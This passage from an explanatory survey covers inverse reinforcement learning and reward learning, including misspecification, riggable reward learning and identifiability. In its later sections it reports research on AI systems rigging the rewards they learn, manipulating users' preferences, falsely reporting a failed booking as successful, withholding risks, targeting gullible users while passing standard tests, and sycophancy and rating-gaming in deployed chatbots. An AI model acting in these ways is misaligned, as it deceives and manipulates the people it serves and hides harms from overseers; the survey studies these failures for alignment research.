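3. Two minus signs turn the intended pair into its negation, so these two are almost equally simple.

They also conjecture that the intended pair is much more complex than the last three. It has to include, for instance, how far an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for goods, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so a full description of behaviour doesn't contain the answer. The case against simplicity doesn't depend on this conjecture, because the third step holds however simple the intended pair is.

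The constants are small only in a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language that gives the intended pair the shortest code, but they would have to know that pair in advance. Penalising long running times doesn't help, because the degenerate pairs can run almost as fast as the policy. Others suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex, but a learner could satisfy that rule by using the fourth pair in some states and the fifth in the rest.

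The theorem shows that a learner can't recover people's values from their behaviour if it assumes nothing about them except simplicity, but not how much more it must assume. The weak assumption that people do better by their own values than chance would is enough to exclude the negated pair, but not to distinguish forgetfulness from a taste for cold tea. Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions, and infer that people must share some, since people routinely judge one another's wants and mistakes and often agree.

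Evidence about how a person reaches a decision might also help. In their poker example, Alice holds a full house that only one possible hand can beat, and she calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and believe from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The two rewards are exact opposites. An observer who could see Alice's reasoning could tell which she had, provided they knew what the symbols in her head stood for.

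### Which errors are harmless

Most learners do assume a rule for how people choose, and the rule is partly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how wrong it can be. Let f be the rule that the learner assumes and g the rule that people follow. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward R̂ for which

f(R̂) = g(R\*)

where R\* is the true reward. They then ask whether R̂ ranks all policies in the same order as R\*, or at least has the same optimal policies.

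| What the learner assumes | What is true | Same ranking of policies | Same optimal policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal choice with one β | Soft-optimal choice with another β | Yes | Yes |
| Soft-optimal choice | Every action has some chance, and the best actions have the highest | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| Maximum causal entropy with one entropy weight | The same with another weight | Yes | Yes |
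| Optimal choice | Any other rule | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Any of these rules, with a wrong discount or wrong dynamics | The same rule with the right ones | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the reward, as in the kitchen example. The second row's result is more surprising because it covers many systematic errors. For example, a person who takes more care with knives than with teaspoons has a β that varies between states, but the best action is still the most likely one in every state. The learner therefore finds the optimal policies for that environment, though it may misjudge the trade-offs between other policies. The result doesn't cover Alice's procrastination, because on most days the action she is most likely to take is the wrong one.

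Skalse and Abate were surprised by the result on discounting, since researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. Suppose an essay takes Alice 1 unit of effort and brings a reward of 5 after 100 steps, and her discount factor is 0.98. The reward is worth 5 × 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.66 to her now, so she usually relaxes. A learner that knows the effort required and β, but assumes a discount factor of 0.99, solves R × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.66 and infers a reward of 1.8. An error of about 1 per cent in the discount factor has cut the inferred reward by almost two thirds. The error also changes the advice, because at a discount factor of 0.99 the true reward is worth 1.83 now, which justifies the effort, while the inferred reward still favours relaxing.

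Some restrictions on the reward remove the problem. For instance, if only one transition has a nonzero reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal.

These first results were all or nothing, and Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct behaviour. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance between rewards, and concluded that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors. Plain numerical distance was unsuitable because it depends on the scale of the rewards, which does not affect preferences. They instead remove the differences that never affect how policies rank, such as potential shaping, which adds bonuses that are later offset. They then scale both rewards to length 1 and take half the distance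 between them. The result is 0 for rewards that rank all policies alike and 1 for exact opposites.

For example, if tea is worth 0.01 more than coffee and β is 1, a soft-optimal person picks tea 50.25 per cent of the time. If a slight habit lowers that to 49.75 per cent, the learner infers that coffee is worth 0.01 more. A change of half a percentage point in behaviour has moved the inferred reward by the maximum distance of 1. The mistake matters little if the person hardly cares which drink they get, but the learner can't be sure of that, because someone with strong preferences and very unreliable choices would produce the same frequencies.

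### Learning the errors from data

If no simple rule describes people, a learner might infer the planner along with the reward. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this with a neural network as the planner in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). Such a method needs a further assumption because of the no-free-lunch theorem, and Armstrong and Mindermann describe the two that Shah and colleagues used. The network can start as a noisily rational planner and then adapt to the person's behaviour, which assumes that people are close to rational. Or it can train on tasks whose reward the learner already knows.

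With simulated demonstrators, learning the planner could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network only approximates exact planning, and the loss from that approximation was much larger than the gain from learning the planner.

A learner that interacts with people could give them tasks with known rewards, for example by paying them to score points in a game. It could then immediately rule out a planner that minimises reward. The learner would still have to assume that people care about the points and that they make the same kinds of mistake in other tasks, although someone may play carefully for money and still put off writing an essay.

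Chan, Critch and Dragan argued in 2021 that a person's biases can help a learner infer their reward function. They simulated biased people by altering the Bellman equation. A learner that modelled the bias correctly could learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. A learner that treated the biased person as merely noisy could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its prior.

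For example, suppose Alice's essay earns a reward R on a fixed day and takes 1 unit of effort. If she is patient and likes to finish early, she starts on the first day whenever R is above 1, so her starting then reveals little more than that. An impatient Alice values a reward d days away at R/(1 + d), and starts once this reaches 1. If she starts four days before the reward but not five, R is at least 5 and less than 6. This estimate depends on knowing her bias. If she instead values the reward at R/(1 + 2d), the same behaviour implies that R is at least 9 and less than 11.

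### Demonstrators who all fall short

A learner may need only a limit on how badly people choose, not a full account of why. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give each demonstrator k a declared bound εₖ. Let d be the vector of the shares of discounted time that a policy spends on each state and action. A reward r stays in the feasible set if

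(largest possible r·d) − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k

with the entries of r at least zero and adding up to 1. Earlier work on feasible sets had relied on an optimal demonstrator, who corresponds to ε = 0.

Suppose one person drinks green and herbal tea equally often, another drinks black and herbal equally often, and both bounds are 0.5. If a reward puts everything on green tea, the second person falls short of the best by 1, so the learner rejects it. The learner also rejects a reward for black tea alone, because the first person never drinks it. It keeps a reward for herbal tea alone, although each person drinks herbal only half the time. It also keeps a reward split evenly between green and black, so some ambiguity remains.

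Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the feasible set. They also prove that if the demonstrators are varied enough, the truly optimal policy is at least nearly optimal under every remaining reward, even if no demonstrator came close to that policy. They construct datasets on which the error of maximum entropy and ranking methods stays fixed while the bound on their own method's error becomes arbitrarily small. Their experiments in a grid world and in language model fine-tuning agreed with the theory.

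The guarantees require known dynamics and correct bounds. If someone had declared a bound of 0.4 for the tea drinkers, the learner would have discarded the true reward. A bound of 1 is always safe, but it excludes nothing, so the no-free-lunch result applies again. The bounds are also in units of the reward that the learner is trying to find, so ordinary behaviour can't confirm them. Tests with known rewards could measure a person's skill, assuming it carries over to tasks where the reward is unknown.

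### Missing information and false beliefs

Sometimes the demonstrator knew something that the dataset omits. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which doctors give treatment A to the 25 per cent of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the dataset omits blood pressure, a standard learner may infer that B is better and that the doctors were wrong a quarter of the time.

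Their method assumes that the doctors were nearly optimal and estimates how much missing information would account for their choices. It first fits one reward to all the recorded cases and holds it fixed. It then adds a separate adjustment zₙ to the reward for each patient n, and looks for the adjustments with the smallest total size, Σ‖zₙ‖, that explain the remaining choices to a set accuracy. In tests that included simulated navigation and cancer treatment, the adjustments grew as the researchers hid more information.

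A large total is a reason to distrust the dataset, but it doesn't identify the missing facts or show that the doctors were right, since real mistakes would also call for adjustments. Interaction helps here because a learner that can ask what the doctor saw, or record it next time, no longer has to guess.

Economists face a harder version of this problem, in which people may hold false beliefs about what their actions do. Rawat and Rust explain that choices alone cannot identify rewards, beliefs and the discount factor together. In the kitchen example, the learner has only two frequencies, for sweeping a dirty floor and for sweeping a clean one. From these it would have to recover a discount factor, four beliefs about what each action does in each state, and at least two rewards.

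The usual solution is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true dynamics. Rawat and Rust point out that methods that learn directly from recorded transitions also make this assumption implicitly. In one study they describe, researchers instead treated the reward in professional tennis as known, 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and inferred what servers believed about each direction of serve. They attributed the players' suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs. Few activities have so clear a goal, and Rawat and Rust report relatively little work on whether people in general choose badly because they can't optimise or because their beliefs are false.

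### Asking the person

A machine that works beside someone can ask whether they wanted the tea cold, and the approach Christiano criticised included clarifying questions. But an answer is still behaviour, so the learner needs a rule that connects answers to values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that changing the order of questions alters what people report about their own values. The negated pair also predicts the same answers as the intended pair.

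If the woman says "I forgot it", the learner can count this as evidence for forgetfulness over a taste for cold tea only by assuming that people usually report their mistakes honestly. That is much weaker than assuming that people choose optimally, and people rely on it every day. But a designer has to build it into the learner, because no number of answers could establish it.

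## From 2020: how a learner that acts can distort what it learns

A robot that asks a person what they want also chooses how to ask. Suppose the kitchen robot has time for one job a day, and the person wants either the floor swept or the oven cleaned. The robot sweeps well, so sweeping is worth 10 to someone who wants a clean floor. It cleans ovens badly, so that job is worth only 4 to someone who wants a clean oven. The wrong job is worth nothing. At the start, the robot believes there is a 40 per cent chance that the person wants the floor swept.

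The robot can ask "Floor or oven?", which the person answers truthfully, or it can ask "Shall I just do the floor, as usual?" Everyone who wants the floor done says yes to the second question, but so do most people who would prefer the oven, so the overall chance of a yes is 90 per cent. Suppose the robot treats the answer as final, and its score depends on the reward it infers.

| Question | Chance that the robot infers "floor" | Average score under the inferred reward | Average value to the person |
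|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 40% | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Leading | 90% | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 | 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.4 |

A robot that maximises its score asks the leading question, which leaves the person worse off. The learners from 2009 to 2018 that chose their own queries or experiments also influenced their evidence, but they were judged only on the accuracy of their estimates, so they gained nothing by inferring one reward rather than another.

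### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formally defined the hazard that an agent's actions can distort the reward function it learns. Earlier designs typically learned a reward function in one stage and optimised it in another, but the paper studied an agent that does both at the same time, in a single run.

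Let h be the complete record of the agent's actions and observations. A reward-learning process ρ is any rule that gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h, ρ) once the record is complete. The value of a policy π is then

V(π) = Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h, ρ) R(h)

with the outer sum running over records and the inner one over reward functions. In an ordinary decision problem, the policy affects only what happens. Here it also affects which reward function judges what happens.

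A process is **uninfluenceable** if facts about the environment settle the reward and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. If μ stands for a possible environment, there must be some rule P(R | μ) for which

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

A process is **unriggable** if, from any point in the run onwards, the average reward function that the agent expects to learn is the same whatever policy it follows. The kitchen robot's process is riggable because asking the leading question instead of the neutral one raises the average from 40 per cent "floor" to 90 per cent.

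In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. The banker reward is easier to satisfy, yielding 10 compared with 1 for the doctor reward. This learning rule can fall into any of three classes, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of process |
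|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

With separate coin tosses, the child can't push the average towards banking. But if the parents disagree, the reward depends on which parent the child chooses rather than on a fact about the world.

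Armstrong and colleagues show why this matters with a chess example. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its colour wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards without swapping the colours, so that it is rewarded if the other colour wins. Each reward remains equally likely, so the process is unriggable. The agent still gains by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

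Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the paper proves a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable process with the same average reward after every record, and therefore the same optimal behaviour. Constructing it may require a larger set of possible environments and some strange rewards. For the child with independent parents, the constructed reward is 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor if both parents would say "banker", and an equal mixture of banker and doctor if they would disagree. If the mother says "banker", these two cases are equally likely, and their average is the banker reward.

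The chess agent's learning process also has such an equivalent, and losing deliberately is still optimal under it, so an agent that cannot influence what it learns about may still be learning about the wrong thing.

### Worse under every candidate reward

Suppose that asking the mother costs the child 1 point under both rewards.

| Choice | Value under the banker reward | Value under the doctor reward | Reward the child learns | Child's score |
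|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 point under either reward, but the child asks the mother because 9 is more than 1. Ordinary uncertainty about the reward could not justify this choice, because an agent that was unsure which reward was right, and could not change which one was right, would ask the father.

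Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an optimal agent never does it if its learning process is unriggable, and that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its rewards would make the optimal agent do it. A relabelling changes the reward functions but keeps the structure of the learning process. Including the penalty for asking the mother in both reward functions is one example.

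The paper's experiment represents the story as a 4 × 3 grid. Money lies one square north of the agent's starting point and a stethoscope one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. Every step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, and an agent that asks nobody gives each career a probability of one half. The researchers stipulated that the mother's answer is correct. They trained a standard learner, which accepts the first answer it hears, and a "counterfactual" learner, whose target is whatever the mother would say if asked.

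| Answers the agent expects | What the standard learner does | Its score by its own measure | Its true score | Counterfactual learner's true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Two independent coin tosses | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
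| Both the same, "banker" or "doctor" | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard learner walks across the grid to hear an answer it can already predict, because only a spoken answer counts. In the second row, it knows that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids asking and credits itself with half the value of the money. The experiment illustrates the theorems, but the grid is tiny and the agents' beliefs are given, so it can't show how often practical systems would behave this way.

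### The counterfactual remedy

Armstrong and colleagues explain their remedy with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can't influence its target. If the target is the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, the agent can write its own. That problem disappears when the target is the reward that would have been there in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write a note, but it can't learn from that note what somebody would otherwise have written.

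The general method is to choose a default policy π₀ and define the reward as what the original process would have learned under it:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

This makes any learning process uninfluenceable. If the kitchen robot's default is to ask "Floor or oven?", it treats a yes to the leading question only as evidence of how the person would have answered the neutral one.

The remedy has drawbacks. Someone must choose the default, the robot must predict a conversation that never takes place, and designers must define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine. More seriously, Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Designers would therefore have to settle much of the process in advance, whereas the work on off switches was meant to let people correct a machine after they had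 started it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to change.

### The reply from assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a reward that is fixed from the start but known only to the person. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* quotes Rohin Shah's argument that this removes the problem. The best policy in such a game must treat answers as evidence about a fixed fact, and no one can expect evidence to move their beliefs in a particular direction.

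In the kitchen example, a robot that knows how people respond to the leading question treats a yes as weak evidence. By Bayes' theorem, a yes raises the probability of "floor" from 40 per cent only to 0.4/0.9, or 44 per cent, while a no lowers it to zero. The average over both answers is 0.9 × 44 + 0.1 × 0 = 40 per cent, the same as before the question. The robot expects to earn 4.4 by asking the leading question and 6.4 by asking the neutral one, so it asks the neutral one.

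Several assumptions support this result:

- The person has a true reward that the robot's actions cannot change.
- The robot's prior doesn't depend on what the robot plans to do.
- The robot maximises the true reward, not the reward it will later believe in.
- The robot updates by Bayes' rule and takes into account which question it asked.

Together these remove the robot's motive to rig, even if its model of people is wrong, but they don't make its conclusions accurate. Suppose the leading question saves the robot 0.1 in effort, and the robot wrongly believes that people answer it truthfully. The robot asks it, expecting 6.5, but delivers 4.5. The person gets almost the same poor result as from a robot with a motive to rig.

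*Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* replies that the difficulty has moved into the assumptions. It argues that to interpret answers correctly, designers would have to supply a theory of human preferences, including preferences about preferences, and that machine learning could not provide the theory's key assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports this, because it shows that a learner cannot work out from behaviour alone how that behaviour relates to values. Shah's argument rules out deliberate rigging by an ideal Bayesian machine, but a real machine would still need a good model of how its own conduct affects what people say.

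### Changing the person

So far the robot has distorted only its estimate, and the person who said yes still wants a clean oven. But a robot could instead spend months persuading the person that ovens don't matter. The person would then truthfully answer "floor" to a neutral question, and a perfectly accurate learner would report that answer. Better inference would not prevent this, because the robot has changed the true reward, which the learner assumes is fixed.

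Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people's preferences do change in this way. After making a choice, people often come to value the chosen option more, especially if their preference was weak to begin with. People also favour a medical treatment more when a doctor gives its survival rate rather than the equivalent death rate. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking about preferences is itself an intervention, so even a neutral question may help create the preference it is meant to measure.

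In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extended the MDP to include such changes. At each step the person has a cognitive state θ (covering preferences, beliefs and emotions), which determines the reward function R_θ. The dynamics become P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so the machine's action can change the person as well as the world.

Carroll and colleagues' central example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown one at −100. The first showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further showing at +100. If the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at the time, three showings total +100, so turning him into a conspiracy theorist is the best policy over any period longer than two steps. Bob's preferences before and after the change disagree about every policy,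 so choosing one requires deciding which preferences count. Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards for deciding this.

| Standard | Whose preferences judge an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that moment | Favours making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores objections the person had before the change |
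| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences and make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the machine | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences beyond that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that moment, provided the machine leaves their development unchanged | Often permits little except inaction |
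| Myopic reward | The person's now, counting only the next step | Still permits short-term influence, and makes the machine less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody declares correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have, each of which must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

The initial-reward standard ignores a person's later preferences, which makes it seem safe but can leave the person stuck with a choice they regret. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A machine following this standard would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

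Limiting how far ahead the machine plans helps only with some kinds of influence. A longer horizon makes more elaborate manipulation possible and gives it more time to work, but it can also reveal harms that a shorter one would miss. For example, clickbait gains attention at first but later loses users' trust, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

Carroll and colleagues found that each standard either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be useful. Their toy cases prove that each standard can fail, but not that it usually does. They also assume that the machine has complete information about every possible reward function and how people change, so better inference would not settle the choice of standard. Bob's ratings alone would not settle it either, because they could equally describe someone who hates exercise and comes to love it, a change many people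 would approve of.

Kanwal and Tran propose that designers regulate how people's preferences develop, instead of treating current preferences as a target. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a population whose norms change.

### From a fixed record to a feedback loop

A passive offline learner can't influence its dataset, because the data was recorded before it began learning. But once someone deploys a system trained on that dataset, the system helps produce the next one, so a series of offline training rounds isn't offline as a whole. Suppose the kitchen robot learns from a year of video that the person likes a clean floor, and starts sweeping every morning, so the person stops. If the manufacturer trains a second robot on the new video and ignores what the first one did, the second robot may infer that the person doesn't care about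 the floor.

Retraining doesn't necessarily correct such errors. Carroll and colleagues point out that once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, a new survey of his preferences will show that he wants more conspiracy theories.

Chatbots can create the same loop. Developers infer what users want from behaviour such as a thumbs-up, and a model trained on these ratings affects the ratings its successors learn from. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated this process. They started with a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played its users and rated its replies, and the researchers repeatedly trained the model on its latest ratings.

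In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see that it had. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. The false report distorted the evidence without changing what the user wanted. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave higher ratings later in the conversation if they had tried it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to try it.

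The model also learned to treat gullible users differently. Even when they made up only 2 per cent of simulated therapy users, it encouraged harmful behaviour in them and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, showed no change from the original model. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training data. Filtering out the worst conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking at all.

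All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward bad behaviour. The study therefore shows that training can produce manipulative strategies, but it doesn't measure how often real users would reward them. Since then, several studies have examined real feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Trials with a small number of users had looked good, but OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. The company thinks the ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy, but it had changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't isolate their effect.

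*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled test at Meta. The company trained a model to predict which replies would receive a heart emoji, and used its predictions as part of a chatbot's reward. When hearts had a low weight in the reward, real users gave 9.7 per cent more of them. When the weight was high, they gave 28 per cent more, but the chatbot's helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent. It also sometimes said goodbye for no reason, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 per cent. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot had learned to produce something that accompanies satisfaction. This is a far milder form of gaming the evidence than the behaviour in the simulations.

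In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for more serious effects, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, which concerned beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up than average. Ratings were also above average when users had visibly adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words, which they often regretted. A developer who relied on ratings would therefore detect some harms but miss those that users fail to notice.

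The same team tested a standard preference model, a program that scores replies during training. Choosing replies by its scores didn't greatly change how many were disempowering, so users' approval doesn't automatically become an incentive in training.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, questioned the common view that training on human preferences is the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three families of open models after each stage of training, using three benchmarks. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points where it did. Much of the sycophancy that earlier researchers attributed to feedback may therefore come from the text and example answers that models learn from earlier.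 But these models trained on prepared pairs of better and worse replies, so the study didn't test a system whose own conversations with users supply its later training data.

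## From 2021: which rewards behaviour can and cannot tell apart

People make systematic mistakes, and a learner that acts can change both what they say and what they want, but suppose that neither problem arises. The demonstrator is soft-optimal, and the learner knows β, the dynamics and the discount factor, and has watched long enough to know the exact probability of every action in every state. Ng and Russell showed in 2000 that many rewards can fit even a complete policy, but machine-learning researchers still lacked an exact description of the rewards that fit a soft-optimal one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) gave one in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, and worked out how far a second environment would narrow down the possible rewards.

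### The rewards that fit one environment

Set β to 1. A soft-optimal demonstrator takes action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a) is the smoothed value of the state. Taking logarithms, writing out Q and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The learner knows everything on the right-hand side except V. Cao and colleagues proved that the policy gives no information about V, because any function of the state can take its place and produce a reward that fits the policy. For any such choice of V, adding γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) to the reward gives Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s). The exponentials of these Q-values, summed over actions, equal exp V(s), since the action probabilities add up to 1. The chosen V is therefore the smoothed value function for that reward, and π is the soft-optimal policy.

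Behaviour therefore leaves one number per state undetermined. The kitchen has two states and two actions, so there are four rewards to find, but behaviour provides only two independent frequencies. The robot could work out both the value of a clean floor and the penalty for sweeping only because it assumed that nothing else mattered to the person.

A smaller example shows what the free numbers can hide. In state X (say, home), a person can "stay" there or "go" to state Y (say, the beach). Once at Y, they remain there and have no choices to make. The discount factor is 0.5. Under reward A, the person gets 0.693 (the logarithm of 2) for every step at the beach. Under reward B, they get 0.693 for choosing "go" and nothing at the beach. Under reward C, they lose 0.693 for every step that begins at home.

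| Reward | "Stay" in X | "Go" in X | Each step in Y | V(X) | V(Y) | Chance of "go" | Chance of "go" if the road loops back to X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 1.386 | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| C | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under all three rewards, the person goes half the time, so no amount of watching them on the open road can tell the rewards apart. If a diversion makes "go" lead back home, someone who likes the beach gains nothing by driving and chooses at random, while someone who likes driving is twice as likely to go as to stay, because exp(0.693) is 2.

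Rewards A and C differ by 0.693 everywhere. A constant difference never affects behaviour, so mixing up A and C does no harm. A and B differ by potential shaping, a change that adds a bonus and later takes it back. B gives 0.693 more than A for the drive, then 0.693 less for each step at the beach. Discounted to the moment of choice, these deductions add up to exactly 0.693. Cao and colleagues' formula implies that potential shaping is the only ambiguity when rewards have the form r(s, a) and the demonstrator is soft-optimal.

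### When shaping stops being harmless

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that potential shaping preserves optimal behaviour under any dynamics, provided the bonus depends on where the agent actually arrives. If the road loops back home, the driver gets neither the 0.693 bonus for reaching the beach nor the later deductions. Reward B attaches the bonus to the action instead, so the driver collects it wherever the road leads. More generally, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) proved in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for rewards on states and actions, a learner facing new environments must know the reward up to a constant, not just up to potential shaping.

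Letting the reward depend on the next state creates another ambiguity, which Joar Skalse and colleagues called S′-redistribution. A learner can move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. With the good broom, which cleans the floor three times in four, a person who gains 1 from each successful stroke behaves exactly like one who gains 0.75 from every stroke. With the worn broom, which works one time in five, the first person's average gain falls to 0.2, while the second's stays at 0.75.

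Skalse and colleagues sorted these undetectable changes by the kind of data the learner has. If the learner sees a soft-optimal policy and knows β, the only changes it can't detect are shaping and redistribution. If it doesn't know β, it also can't tell the scale of the reward. An optimal demonstrator reveals the least, because the learner can't detect any change that keeps the best actions best.

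### Assumptions that narrow the set

A learner that can't change the environment can still rule out rewards by assuming something about their form, most commonly that the reward depends only on the state. On the open road, this assumption excludes B and leaves A, plus or minus a constant. The two actions have the same immediate reward and the same probability, so they must lead to states of equal value, and V(X) = V(Y) is enough to determine everything else.

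This works only if the person's actions lead to different states. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covers the extreme case, where no action affects the next state and so all policies have the same value under a state-only reward. Cao and colleagues found the exact condition for recovering a state-only reward, up to a constant, in deterministic environments and in random ones with enough distinct actions. Two states are linked if different actions from the same state can lead to them. The learner can recover the reward exactly when chains of these links connect all the states.

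A world that alternates between day and night fails the test, because no action affects whether it is day or night. With γ = 0.5, adding 1 to the reward of every daytime state and subtracting 2 from the reward of every night-time state changes no decision. The learner can find out what the person likes to do by day and by night, but not whether they prefer day or night.

A known deadline can also make the reward identifiable, without requiring it to depend only on the state. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied deterministic environments in which the person has a fixed number of steps and the reward stays the same throughout. From a single starting state, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the learner can always recover the differences between totals. To recover the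 rewards of single actions, it treats each trajectory as a linear equation and needs enough independent equations. An endless trip to the beach earns the same total under A and B. But if the person must stop after two choices, driving on the last one earns 0.693 under B and nothing under A. On that choice, a beach lover (A) drives half the time and a driver (B) two thirds of the time.

Kim and colleagues point out that behaviour in random environments may not reveal even the totals. If every action leads to a random state, a person who values one state at 10 more than the rest acts exactly like someone indifferent between them.

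The deadline no longer helps if the reward itself may change at every step. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) therefore look for the explanation with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works back from the deadline, keeping the reward fixed for as long as a single reward fits the policy, and then starts a new one. They prove that this finds the minimum number of switches in polynomial time. We can't tell from the policy alone whether people's preferences really switch rarely.

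Economists have a bolder remedy, which Kang traces to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002. The analyst first fixes the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, then uses the formula to calculate V and all the other rewards. On the open road, an analyst who sets the reward for staying at home and for being at the beach to zero will always get reward B, even for people who love the beach. The data will not contradict this result, but the choice of anchor determines what the model predicts when the road closes.

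### A second environment

Evidence from another environment can replace these assumptions. If the same reward governs behaviour in two environments, the formula must give the same answer for both. With subscripts for the environments, equating the two versions gives

log π₁(a | s) − log π₂(a | s) = V₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) V₂(s′) − V₁(s) + γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) V₁(s′)

The learner knows the left side. The right side contains two unknown values for each state, and each pair of state and action gives one linear equation. Cao and colleagues proved that if the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant.

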